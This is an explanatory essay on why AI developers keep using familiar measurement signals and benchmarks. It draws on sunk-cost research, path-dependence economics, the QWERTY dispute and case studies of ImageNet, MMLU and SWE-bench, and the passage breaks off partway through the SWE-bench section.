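# How past investment in measurement shapes the signals AI developers trust

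## Sunk costs, switching costs and path dependence

AI developers train and judge their systems on recorded signals such as test scores, ratings from human readers, sensor readings and billing records. Collecting these signals costs money. Once a developer has paid to set up the collection of a signal, continuing to collect it costs little, and the developer may keep using it after a better one becomes available. How often that happens, and whether it is a mistake, is partly a question about AI and partly an old question in economics.

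Suppose a company has paid contractors for three years to read pairs of answers and choose the better one, and it trains its customer-support chatbot to produce answers that win these comparisons. Its engineers come to suspect that the contractors favour long, courteous answers. They think a better measure would be whether the customer's problem was still solved a week later, but collecting that data would require new software, new privacy terms and a follow-up survey. The company keeps using the contractors' choices. An outsider could not tell from this decision alone whether the company is reluctant to abandon the comparisons because it paid for them, has calculated that the survey would be too expensive, or wants figures it can compare with those of other companies.

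### Signals and pipelines

A measurement pipeline is the people, software, contracts and data formats that turn events into a recorded signal. In the support company, the people are the contractors and whoever wrote their instructions. The software shows the contractors two answers and discards the work of anyone who clicks too fast. A contract sets the price of a comparison and the permitted uses of the results. Each row of data holds two answers and a winner, and the training code accepts only that format. A survey would collect responses from customers instead of contractors, record a yes or no about a single conversation, and arrive a week late. To use it, the company would have to rebuild most of the pipeline.

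The clicks are a training signal, the quantity that training adjusts a system to increase or predict. An evaluation signal is the quantity people use to judge a finished system, such as its score on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule). One pipeline can supply both. Errors in the training signal make the chatbot worse, while errors in the evaluation signal mislead the people deciding whether to sell it but leave the chatbot unchanged. Developers who replace the training signal have to train again, and if they replace the evaluation signal, they can't compare new results with any earlier ones unless someone re-scores the old systems.

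Nearly all such signals are proxies, which stand in for something harder to measure. For example, the company wants to know how many problems were solved, but it counts clicks. Proxies also tend to become less informative once people optimise for them, which is known as Goodhart's law. If long answers win comparisons, training will produce long answers, and the win rate will rise while the share of solved problems stays the same. So a pipeline that was a sound purchase three years ago may be a poor guide now, even though nothing in it has broken.

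### Money already spent

A sunk cost is money or effort that has been spent and cannot be recovered. The sunk-cost fallacy is treating it as a reason to continue. In the best-known field test, reported in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, Arkes and Blumer (1985) randomly assigned the first 60 buyers of a university theatre's season ticket to pay the normal $15, $2 less, or $7 less. They excluded six people who had bought as couples, leaving 54. Over the first five plays, those who had paid full price used an average of 4.11 tickets each, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 in the two discount groups. Because the prices were assigned at random and the tickets were the same, the amount already paid seems to have increased attendance. The groups did not differ significantly over the last five plays.

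That is decent evidence for a modest effect. The comparisons were one-tailed, with fewer than twenty people in each group, and the only significant difference in the overall analysis was between the two halves of the season. It also matters that the theatre effect faded after about six months, because measurement pipelines last for years.

One of Arkes and Blumer's questionnaires comes closer to the pipeline case. Students imagined owning a printing company that had just spent $200,000, on delivery trucks in one version and on a new press in the other. A bankrupt competitor then offered them a press for $10,000 that was 50% faster than their current one and about half as costly to run. In the truck version, 49 of 64 students would buy it, compared with 43 of 81 in the press version. The proportional improvement was the same in both versions, and the press owners who declined gave reasons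 such as already having a good new press. Arkes and Blumer attributed the difference to a wish not to appear wasteful.

Another of their results may matter more for measurement. Students asked to imagine they had already spent $10 million on an aircraft that a rival had outdone rated its chance of financial success at 41 out of 100, while students with nothing yet invested rated it at 34. If the same thing happens in laboratories, a team that has paid for a signal may come to overrate it in good faith, and the team's assurance that the signal is valid is then weaker evidence. But these were students answering questions about imaginary firms. A real laboratory has budget reviews, and usually someone whose career would benefit from replacing the signal, and these might correct the bias.

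### Money still to spend

Suppose a lab has spent $10 million on a pipeline whose signal will be worth $20 million over the coming years, after running costs. It could build a better pipeline for $4 million. The table shows the lab's position, in millions of dollars, if it keeps the old pipeline and if it builds a new one whose signal is worth $3 million or $6 million more than the old one's.

| | Keep the old | Build, signal worth 3 more | Build, signal worth 6 more |
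|---|---|---|---|
| Already spent | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Still to spend | 0 | −4 | −4 |
| Future value | 20 | 23 | 26 |
| Total | 10 | 9 | 12 |

The $10 million already spent appears in every column, so changing it to $100 million or zero would not affect the ranking. The lab should switch only if the gain in future value exceeds the switching cost, which is what it must still spend to replace one pipeline with the other. A gain of $3 million is too small to justify switching, even though the lab knows a better signal exists, but a gain of $6 million is enough. If the lab then stays because of the $10 million, it commits the sunk cost fallacy.

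In practice, the switching cost is more than the builder's bill. The lab may also have to run both pipelines temporarily, retrain staff, buy its way out of a contract and re-score old systems. If this adds $3 million, the total is $7 million, more than the $6 million improvement is worth. Past spending can also leave the lab with working software and practised staff, which make the old pipeline cheap to run. That saving belongs in the "future value" row. When a manager says "we've already built it", an outsider cannot tell whether the manager is wrongly counting the $10 million already spent or correctly counting the savings.

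A measure can stay in use without any past investment, simply because it is easy to use. A researcher who picks a quantity because it is easy to count shows the streetlight effect, the tendency to search where searching is easy rather than where the answer is likely to be.

### The value of using what others use

*Path Dependence*, an article on the economic history site EH.net, explains that a track gauge is more valuable to a railway when more of the railways it connects with use the same gauge. Benchmarks work in much the same way, because a lab can compare its score with its competitors' scores on a common benchmark but not on a private test, however good. This is one possible explanation for why computer-vision research is concentrated on a few datasets such as ImageNet.

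The economist W. Brian Arthur showed in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) that this kind of benefit can lead an economy to settle on a technology that isn't the most efficient, even when every user chooses sensibly. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), an earlier working paper, explains how this happens.

Two technologies, A and B, compete. Users arrive one at a time, and each is equally likely to be someone who naturally prefers A or someone who naturally prefers B. A user chooses once and keeps the choice. The payoff is the user's own liking for the technology plus a fixed benefit for every earlier adopter of it. Write a and b for the liking that a B-preferring user has for A and for B, s for the benefit per adopter, and nA and nB for the numbers who have already adopted each. This user takes A when

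a + s × nA > b + s × nB, which is the same as nA − nB > (b − a) / s.

Users who prefer B start choosing A once A's lead exceeds their preference for B divided by the benefit per adopter. With a preference of 5 and a benefit of 0.5, that threshold is 10, so these users are indifferent at a lead of 10 and choose A at 11. Users who prefer A were already choosing it, so from then on everyone chooses A and its lead can only grow. B has a matching threshold.

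Until one technology crosses its threshold, the lead goes up or down by one with each new adopter, like a running tally of coin tosses. If the thresholds are equal, each technology wins half the time, depending on the order in which adopters arrive, and it takes a little over a hundred adopters on average for one to win. A larger benefit from each existing adopter produces a winner sooner. If the benefit is 1 per adopter instead of 0.5, the critical lead falls to 5. Reversing the outcome also gets harder with time. When A leads by 11, a subsidy of slightly more than 0.5 would bring the next B-preferring user back to B, but when A leads by 100, the subsidy would have to exceed 45.

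Arthur's result depends on his stated assumptions that users cannot wait, that later adopters add nothing to earlier adopters' benefits, and that nobody owns either technology or sets its price. He also notes that both technologies can survive if the benefits of adoption level off.

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis dispute the assumption about ownership. They take a numerical example of Arthur's in which the first adopter gets a payoff of 10 from A and only 4 from B, but B's payoff rises faster as more people adopt it. Everyone picks A, though B would serve a large population better. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that an owner of B could pay the early users to adopt it and recover the money from later ones. With 100 adopters, B's owner could profitably spend up to 2,090 on these payments and A's owner only 1,450, so B should win.

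This argument works well for video recorders, where firms held the patents, but it is weaker for evaluation signals. An academic benchmark often has no owner who would profit from its spread, so nobody has a reason to pay the first labs to report a better one. A commercial vendor of training data does have one. But AI labs are freer than Arthur's users in that they can report two benchmarks at once.

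### The typewriter dispute

Path dependence means that a present outcome depends on the order of past events as well as on present merits. The most famous example is the typewriter keyboard, though the example is still disputed.

David (1985) recounts the history of the QWERTY keyboard in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*. Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, spent six years rearranging the keys of his machine so that its metal typebars would jam less often, and the arms maker Remington took over manufacturing in 1873. At the start of the 1880s, the United States probably had no more than 5,000 QWERTY machines. Rival designs soon eliminated the typebars and the jamming they caused. Some of these designs had an "Ideal" keyboard, whose home row held ten letters that can spell over 70 percent of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of machines without typebars began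 offering QWERTY as well.

David's explanation starts with touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s on Remington's layout. A typewriter was worth more to an office if typists already knew its keys, which he calls technical interrelatedness. A layout became cheaper to use as more people learned it, an economy of scale. Typists could not easily unlearn what they knew, so their training was a nearly irreversible investment. Manufacturers could change a keyboard cheaply, so they adapted the machines to the typists. As proof that the industry had ended up with the wrong keyboard, David cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s, in which the cost of retraining typists on August Dvorak's rival layout was supposedly recovered within ten days of full-time work.

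Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak. In a magazine version of the argument, *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996), they criticized a Navy study that favored Dvorak. In that study, 14 typists improved from 32 to 56 words a minute after 83 hours on Dvorak, while 18 typists who retrained on QWERTY improved by only 28 percent. But the Navy's report measured the Dvorak group's gain from its first test to its last, and the QWERTY group's gain from the average of its first four tests to the average of its last four. Averaging the first four tests was enough to cut the measured QWERTY gain by almost half. August Dvorak, who owned the patent on the keyboard, was the Navy's leading time-and-motion expert, and according to Earle Strong, a professor at Pennsylvania State University, he ran the experiment himself.

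Strong ran his own test for the General Services Administration, a US government agency, in the 1950s. Ten typists practising the new layout four hours a day needed well over 25 days to get back to their old speed. They then improved more slowly than a matched group practising on QWERTY.

Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY*, noticed that three ergonomic studies cited by Liebowitz and Margolis still put Dvorak ahead, by 2.3, 5 and 6.2 percent. He argued that an advantage of that size should normally be enough to win in a competitive market unless something blocks it.

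Both sides can be right about the numbers. Strong's typists spent at least 100 hours regaining their old speed. If Dvorak then made them 5 percent faster, they would need 2,000 hours of typing, about a full working year, to make up that time. At 2.3 percent they would need more than 4,300. An employer whose typists might leave within the year would be right to refuse. On these figures QWERTY may be slightly worse and still worth keeping, like the lab's existing pipeline when a better one brings $3 million and costs $4 million.

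Kay also found that QWERTY was about as good a remedy for jamming as its designers could have found in 1873. Kay (2013) came to a similar conclusion about national variants such as AZERTY in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*. The layout suited a problem that later disappeared. The more useful lesson for measurement is probably that a signal can be well chosen and stay in use after the reason for choosing it is gone.

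The economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan looked in laboratory experiments for cases of worse products surviving and found none, according to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021). That should make us expect fewer such cases, though an experiment can hardly reproduce years of acquired habit.

### Three degrees of path dependence

Much of the quarrel comes from using one term for several situations. Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish three.

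In first-degree path dependence, past choices affect the present without making anyone worse off. For example, a lab that happened to store its ratings on a seven-point scale may keep using that scale forever, but a five-point scale would have been no better. Liebowitz and Margolis also include in this category a firm that keeps an inferior technology because running it costs less than buying and running its successor.

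In second-degree path dependence, people regret a choice whose flaws they could not have known about when they made it. The support company bought three years of clicks before anyone knew that contractors favor longer answers. With hindsight it would have chosen differently, but changing now may cost more than it brings.

Third-degree path dependence requires an error that somebody could have avoided or could still correct. People do not adopt a better arrangement even though it is, or was, known and feasible and its benefits exceed all its costs. Only this should be called lock-in, meaning the continued use of an option because of earlier adoption when a better one is known and feasible.

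This test is demanding, and it may exclude nearly every case by definition. Liebowitz and Margolis count the cost of organising a joint move like any other cost. If persuading all the users of a standard to change together would cost more than the change is worth, then in their view no feasible improvement existed. In *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, David disagrees with his critics about what is at stake, and holds that the policy implications of path dependence are subtler than they had presumed and usually quite different.

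The strict test is still useful because anyone who alleges lock-in must name the alternative and the people who could have chosen it. The test also covers failures of coordination. A single lab may lose by dropping a benchmark that its rivals still report, even if five labs would all gain by dropping it together. If the five could have agreed to do so with reasonable effort and did not, that counts as lock-in, even though each lab was right to keep the benchmark while the others did.

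### The installed base

Economists tend to treat the switching cost as a number, but the sociologist Susan Leigh Star and her colleague Karen Ruhleder observed people facing it. Their 1996 paper, *Steps Toward an Ecology of Infrastructure*, followed a computer system built for some 1,400 biologists who study a tiny worm. Most of the biologists they interviewed liked the system, but most had not signed on. Many instead used general internet tools, which were spreading at the time.

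Star and Ruhleder list eight properties of infrastructure, one of which is that it grows on an installed base, the existing equipment, data and habits with which anything new must be compatible. Optical fibres, for example, run along old railway lines. A new measurement pipeline likewise has to feed the existing training code and produce figures that managers know how to read, so it tends to inherit the limits of the old one. The support company could fit its survey into the old format by pairing each solved conversation with an unsolved one and labelling the solved one the winner. The data would come from a new source, but each row would still compare two answers and would not record that a customer came back twice before the problem was solved. This persistence is easy to miss because, on paper, the company would have changed its measure.

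Star and Ruhleder also observe that people notice infrastructure mainly when it breaks down. A proxy that decays under Goodhart's law is easier to miss than a failed server because it keeps producing numbers, which often rise.

### Three questions for any case

*Was a better signal known and affordable at the time?* Answering this requires dates, prices and, as the Navy study shows, evidence from someone other than the inventor of the alternative. Showing that the old signal had flaws is not enough, because every proxy has flaws, including the replacement.

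An old measure may stay in use because developers have already spent money on it, switching costs are high, sharing a measure with others is useful, the measure is cheap, or it is still valid. Newcomers offer a partial test of the first explanation. If a lab that has never owned a measurement pipeline also picks the old measure, its own past spending cannot be the reason. Other people's past spending may still be, because it created the common standard that the newcomer wants to join.

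One test for lock-in is whether developers switched after critics published the old signal's flaws or the alternative became cheaper. Developers who stayed because switching wasn't worthwhile should switch once it is, and if they don't, there is more reason to suspect lock-in. However, it matters which cost fell. Computers made it almost free to rearrange a keyboard, but few people took up Dvorak. Liebowitz and Margolis see this as a sign that Dvorak had little to offer. On David's account, the main expense was always training typists, which computers did not make cheaper.

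## ImageNet and the concentration of research on a few datasets

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that computer-vision researchers have used to train and compare models since about 2010. Critics have documented its faults in detail, and anyone has been able to download corrected labels since 2020, yet most researchers still score their models against the labels of 2012. This makes ImageNet a natural place to look for lock-in, but lock-in is hard to prove because the old labels still work quite well for some purposes.

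### How researchers built ImageNet

ImageNet's categories come from WordNet, a database of English that groups synonyms together and arranges the groups in a hierarchy, so that each breed of dog falls under "dog". *ImageNet* (Deng, 2009) reported 3.2 million images in 5,247 of these categories and aimed to find 500 to 1,000 images for most of WordNet's 80,000 categories. The collection later grew to 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories, according to *Linking ImageNet WordNet Synsets with Wikidata* (2018).

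The benchmark covers only 1,000 categories. It grew out of an annual competition that began in 2010. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that more than fifty institutions took part. Researchers now mostly compare models on the benchmark's 50,000 validation images.

ImageNet's builders filled each category by searching the web for its name and paying workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to check the results. Workers shown candidate images for "pier" only had to pick the ones that contained a pier. Asking this yes-or-no question about each image made a dataset of this size affordable. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) points out that untrained people could not feasibly have chosen the right label from all 1,000.

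But a model has to pick one category out of 1,000, which the workers never did. A photograph of a desk may show a monitor, a keyboard and a mouse, and a worker could truthfully have confirmed any of them. According to *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), the label on such an image typically depends on the search query used to find it.

The scoring rule treats that label as the only right answer. Early competition results often allowed a model five guesses per image, which left some room for pictures of several objects. Papers now mostly report top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the model's single best guess matches the label. A model that answers "keyboard" when the label is "monitor" gets no credit, even if both fill the frame. To raise the score, researchers had to make models better at guessing what somebody had typed into a search engine, though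 nobody had set out to define image recognition that way. *Data and its (dis)contents* (Paullada, Raji and colleagues, 2020) describes how benchmark datasets in general have helped to set the goals and research agendas of machine learning.

### New images and new labels

By 2019, researchers had been tuning models against the same images for most of a decade. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) asked whether the models had just adapted to those images. They collected 10,000 new images from a similar upload period on Flickr, the photo-sharing site the original builders had used, and gave Mechanical Turk workers the original instructions. Every model's accuracy fell on the new images, by 11 to 14 percentage points, with the best model dropping from 83% to 72%.

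The order of the models hardly changed, however. On average, a model's accuracy on the new images followed a straight line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2.

A model that scored 70% on the old images would score about 57.5% on the new ones, and a model that scored 80% would score about 68.6%, so a ten-point lead grows to about eleven. Later models lost slightly less than earlier ones, although they had gone through more rounds of tuning and should have lost the most if researchers had been fitting their models to the old images. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were a little harder, and they could recover nearly the original scores by keeping only the easiest candidate images.

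*Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) kept the old images and replaced the labels. The team gathered candidate labels from six models, chosen because together they proposed 97.1% of the labels that five experts had given to a sample of 256 images. The team kept the original label where all the models agreed with it, which left 24,889 of the 50,000 images for people to check. Five workers judged each candidate, and a statistical method weighted their answers by how often each worker seemed to err. This produced 57,553 labels on 46,837 images. The team dropped the other 3,163 because no label survived. Under the new labels, a model scored a point if its best guess was any of an image's accepted labels.

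A one-point gain on the original ImageNet labels corresponded to a gain of 0.86 points on the new labels for the weaker half of the models, but only 0.51 points for the stronger half. Some of the best models also agreed with the new labels more often than the original labels did.

The category "desktop computer" helps to explain the falling return. More than three quarters of the images in this category also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. A model that picked one of the correct labels at random would match ImageNet's label about 30% of the time, but two leading models matched it 71.1% of the time. They had apparently learned which of several correct labels ImageNet's procedure tended to favour. This is an example of Goodhart's law, and it seems to account for part of the decade's reported progress.

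Only the 2020 study found diminishing returns, probably because Recht and colleagues copied the original labelling procedure along with its quirks. A model that had learned those quirks would therefore have improved on their images too. Their test could detect memorised images but not learned quirks that both sets of labels shared. The newer models in the 2020 study may also explain some of the difference.

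### What the field did with the corrections

Volkov and colleagues report that top-1 accuracy on ImageNet is still the most commonly reported figure in visual recognition, and that researchers still predominantly use the 2012 labels. The team trained seven annotators and rechecked all the validation images. It found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, 33.3% of the images needed more than one label, and 3.8% showed nothing from any of the 1,000 categories.

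The new labels changed some comparisons more than others. Among the ten models the team tested, the top two and the bottom three kept their places, while the vision model EfficientNetV2 fell from third to fifth. The effect on general-purpose systems was larger. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gained 5.1 points, while EVA-02, the best of the specialised vision models, gained 0.05, so the gap between them shrank from 18.8 points to 13.7. A researcher choosing between two strong vision models can probably still use the old labels, but they noticeably overstate how far a general-purpose system trails a specialised one.

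Researchers therefore knew of a better signal, and the 2020 labels are free to download. Scoring a model on both sets takes little compute, and many older models are public. Agreeing on which labels to use is harder. Earlier relabelling projects gave estimates from 11.0% to 21.6% for the share of images that need several labels, so there is no single corrected ImageNet for everyone to adopt. Accepting several answers also makes the scores incomparable with those of the past decade, as Volkov and colleagues acknowledge. They offer a partial remedy, a set of 38,628 cropped images, each with one labelled object.

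Researchers have also built other test sets on ImageNet's list of categories, often to check how well models handle sketches or unusual photographs. All of these test sets would still be tied to the old list if ImageNet's labels were replaced. In six of them, Volkov and colleagues estimated error rates 1.7 to 5.8 times those on comparable ImageNet images. The exact multiples are uncertain because the estimate assumes that two chosen models behave alike on old and new pictures.

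Nobody has done the work of agreeing on a replacement for ImageNet, so its continued use looks like a coordination failure that can count as lock-in, though a mild one for researchers who only compare vision models with one another.

### A few datasets, many papers

Research in both vision and language concentrates on a few datasets, and ImageNet is an extreme example. In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) gathered results for 3,765 vision and language benchmarks from Papers With Code, a public repository. The top 10% of language datasets appeared in as many papers as all the others combined, so the average dataset in that group appeared in about nine times as many papers as the average remaining one. In vision, the top 5% appeared in as many papers as the rest, a ratio of about nineteen to one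 per dataset.

Much of this concentration may come from age, since older datasets have had longer to collect users. When the team looked only at datasets whose first results dated from 2018, the top 22% in language and the top 21% in vision matched the rest in each field. An early lead may also have attracted later users, as in Arthur's model of competing technologies. But good datasets would also outlast poor ones if everyone chose purely on merit, and the popularity figures cannot separate these explanations. Ott and colleagues took a partly merit-based view. After studying what popular benchmarks had in common, they advised designers to aim for versatility, breadth and practical usefulness.

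Koch and colleagues (2021) come closer to addressing persistence. According to Ott and colleagues' summary, a few prominent organisations had introduced a large share of the widely used datasets, and the disparity grew over time. Researchers were also increasingly using datasets made for one task for another. We would expect this if availability mattered more than fit, although a dataset can also suit a second task well. Language research was an exception, with more new, purpose-built benchmarks than other areas.

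### What reuse saves

A new benchmark needs software as well as questions. Evaluation harnesses are programs that load a dataset, send its items to a model, and compute and report the score. *Towards Evaluation Engineering* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 57 harnesses and classified 16,560 issues, which are the bug reports, requests and questions that users posted on the code-hosting site GitHub.

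The largest share of the issues, 41.4%, concerned the stage at which a harness connects to models, datasets and automated judges. Of the issues in preparing test items, 76.4% involved finding and loading benchmark data, for example because a file had moved or its format did not match. Errors in computing scores made up only 8.3% of all issues. The problems are therefore mainly in getting the parts to work together, and a team that reuses a benchmark its harness already supports avoids many of them.

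Zhao and colleagues did not measure how many hours a new benchmark takes, and complaint counts are an imperfect substitute because a widely used connection will attract more complaints than an obscure one. Harnesses can also weaken lock-in. Once a harness supports fifty benchmarks, switching between them may take a single line of configuration, and only a test outside the fifty still takes a lot of work to adopt.

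A shared test also gives researchers a common measure of progress, which no harness can supply. In 1969, John Pierce, a research executive at Bell Labs, published an attack on speech recognition as the work of "mad inventors" and discouraged funding for it. *State-of-the-Art* (Campolo, 2025) retells the linguist Mark Liberman's account of how, over the next two decades, shared datasets with automatic scoring gave the field evidence of progress to show sceptical funders. Researchers who had resented being graded soon chose to evaluate their own work as often as they could. Campolo argues that benchmarks limit conflict in a field prone to disputes because rivals can accept the same number without agreeing on a theory.

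### A simulated market for benchmarks

Funders, customers and regulators also react to scores, which may keep a benchmark important after researchers have stopped trusting it. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates this loop with six AI companies, an evaluator, a regulator, a media outlet, four kinds of funder and 51 groups of customers. Each company has a skill level in each of six areas, such as coding and communication. A benchmark score is a weighted sum of those skills plus noise, and a customer's satisfaction is a sum of the same skills with different weights.

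A simplified version of the simulation has two skills and one kind of customer. A company rates 0.9 on coding and 0.5 on communication. If the benchmark weights coding at 80% and communication at 20%, the company scores 0.82. If customers weight them the other way round, their satisfaction is 0.58, which is 0.24 lower than the benchmark score. In the full simulation, funders give money to companies with high scores, so companies have a further reason to invest in the skills that raise their scores.

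The team used the model to compare public tests with tests whose items and weights stay private. Keeping them private narrowed the gap between score and satisfaction on most benchmarks and widened it on a few. These results only suggest hypotheses, as Dave and colleagues say. They chose the weights by hand, and the model started with a mismatch between benchmarks and customers. One hypothesis worth testing on real data is that funders' habits do more than researchers' sunk costs to keep a poor benchmark in use.

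### The case that shared benchmarks worked

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt accepts most of the criticism of benchmarks but still defends their record. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". According to statistical theory, researchers should keep test data hidden. Instead, they published it online and competed on it for years, and the models still kept improving.

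Hardt's explanation is that model rankings carry over from one dataset to another even though scores do not. Models that do better on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten categories, largely do better on ImageNet, and models that do better on ImageNet tend to do better on other datasets. Researchers also built ImageNot, a dataset the same size as ImageNet but made up of noisy web images chosen to be as unlike ImageNet as possible. When they trained the main ImageNet-era model designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

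This is good evidence that an imperfect benchmark can be a sound way to choose among designs, and it fits what Recht's team found. It also gives researchers who kept the 2012 labels a better justification than habit. It is weaker evidence about whether the field was working on the right task. All these datasets test whether a model can put an image in the right category, so agreement among them cannot show what researchers might have built if the standard test had measured something else.

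Hardt also thinks the defence is weaker for language models. Their developers train them on much of the internet, so one model's training data may include more material resembling the test than another's. Many language benchmarks combine dozens of tasks into one ranking, and adding a weak model to the list can change the order at the top. And once models outperform the people or systems grading them, it is hard to produce a reliable answer key.

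### Benchmarks that wear out

Language benchmarks have another weakness, which is that the best models soon all get similar scores. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured this saturation in 60 benchmarks. They took the gap between the best and fifth-best model on each, divided it by the expected statistical error in that gap, and converted the result R into an index:

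saturation = exp(−R²).

An index near 1 means the leading models are too close to tell apart. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more, which the team classed as high or very high saturation.

The number 29 depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculated the error. To stop very large tests from dominating, they treated each test as if it had only the square root of its actual number of questions. Suppose a test has 10,000 questions, the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best scores 88%. Treated as 100 questions, the test has an expected error of about 4.4 points, R is 0.45, and the index is 0.82, so the test counts as saturated. With all 10,000 questions, the error is 0.44 points and the index is practically zero. When the team tried the full counts, only 18.3% of benchmarks stayed in the same one of the five bands. The order of the benchmarks barely changed, however,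 so the ranking is more trustworthy than the total of 29.

The team classed 54.5% of benchmarks over five years old as saturated, compared with 42.9% of those under two years old, a smaller difference than one might expect. The trend in the index with age was not statistically significant, though a regression that included other factors found age and the size of the test to be the most consistent predictors. By this measure, nearly half of the oldest benchmarks could still separate the leading models, so a developer may have good reason to keep using one. The team found no advantage for private test sets, but it compared only four with 56 public ones, too few to settle the matter. If a test is valid, saturation can also mean that models have mastered the task.

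Developers stop reporting even a famous benchmark once it is no longer useful, as they did with MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions on college-level subjects. Hardt notes that when MMLU was at its height, technology executives recited their scores to shareholders. The leading models reviewed in *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) include GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max. By August 2026, none of the developers of these four models still reported scores on MMLU or on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems.

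The Indian company Sarvam AI still reported both MMLU and MATH-500, scoring 90.6% and 98.6%. Those were its most flattering figures, but it also reported 78.7% on GPQA Diamond, a harder science test on which GPT-5.6 scored 94.1%, and 11.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, where Claude Opus 5 scored 64.7%. Past spending probably does not explain Sarvam's choice, because companies that had used MMLU for much longer had already dropped it. A newer developer can use an old, familiar test to show that it has reached a known standard.

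The leading developers gave up MMLU, a test that everyone knew, which counts against any strong version of lock-in. They could still compare models because they moved to other shared tests. Some of these were close to MMLU, such as MMLU-Pro, a harder successor on which Anthropic reported 91.6% for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI also abandoned the coding benchmark SWE-bench in 2026.

Self-interest may explain why MMLU was dropped while ImageNet's flawed labels stayed in use. A developer gains nothing by advertising a score that all its rivals match, so each company has its own reason to drop a saturated benchmark. Wrong labels give no company such a reason as long as the scores still rank models believably. If this is right, developers will abandon a benchmark that no longer sets them apart from rivals much sooner than one that critics have shown to be wrong. Two cases cannot establish this, but researchers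 could test the prediction on other benchmarks.

### Older models in academic papers

Researchers outside the AI companies have been slower to move on, though more in the models they test than in the tests they use. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) searched 112,303 records and identified 18,574 papers that evaluated language models, most of them in medicine or across several fields. They recorded the most capable model tested in each paper. In the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, this was most often GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May 2024. The second most common in 2026 was GPT-4, an even older model.

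They measured the lag with an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmark results and gives GPT-5 a score of 150. The median paper's best model was 10.45 points behind the strongest model publicly available when its researchers ran their tests. That lag is about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and it was growing by about 4 points a year.

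The size of the gap is uncertain because only 18.4% of the papers with readable full text gave the date of their tests. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed a date 180 days before publication, or the model's release date if that was later. In the 746 papers with a stated date and a usable score, the median gap was only 3.52 points. It may be smaller because those papers come from more careful teams, or because the dates assumed for the other papers are too late. The gap remained positive under every assumption Gringras and Salahshoor tried.

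They do not know why researchers chose these models. Their possible explanations include publication delays and the price of access to newer systems, but they did not estimate how much each contributes. The cost of switching models could also play a part. A hospital team that has paid doctors to grade 500 answers from GPT-4o would have to pay them again to grade answers from its successor. If that is an important reason, teams starting their first evaluation would be likely to choose newer models than teams repeating an old one.

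## SWE-bench and its replacement, both abandoned by OpenAI in 2026

Grading a programming task can cost far less than paying doctors to read medical answers, because a computer can run the code and check what it does. SWE-bench, a benchmark made from real bug reports, grades answers this way. AI companies adopted a cleaned-up version, SWE-bench Verified, as their standard evidence of how well a model can program. OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, then withdrew that recommendation in July.

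When OpenAI moved from SWE-bench to SWE-bench Pro, it kept much of the same measurement pipeline, because Pro took its tasks from the same kind of source and scored them in the same way. OpenAI may therefore have been more locked in than its dropping both benchmarks in under six months suggests.

### How a bug report becomes a task

When a user of open-source software reports a bug in a GitHub issue, a programmer can propose a fix by submitting a pull request, a change to the code that often comes with tests to show that it works. If the project's maintainers approve, they merge the change.

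Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) turned these records into a benchmark, *SWE-bench*. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They ran those tests on the code before and after the fix, and kept a task only if at least one test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks.

A model receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, but not the tests. It writes a patch, a set of edits to the code. The scoring software applies the patch and runs the tests that failed before the original fix and passed after it, along with older tests that check whether the patch has broken anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes. In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks.

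Building SWE-bench took very little human labour because the projects' contributors had already written the problems, solutions and tests for their own purposes. Jimenez and colleagues used software to filter this material, and they pointed out that anyone could repeat the process on other Python projects. However, the contributors wrote each test to check one particular fix. Someone who adds a new function and its test in the same pull request has no reason to name the function in the bug report, so the test may depend on a name that the report doesn't give.

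### The Verified set

OpenAI wanted to use SWE-bench in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for tracking dangerous capabilities, but staff found tasks that looked impossible. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. The task was based on a report that the library ignored a setting called `copy`. To pass, a model had to produce a warning in the exact words the developers had later chosen in a discussion the model could not see.

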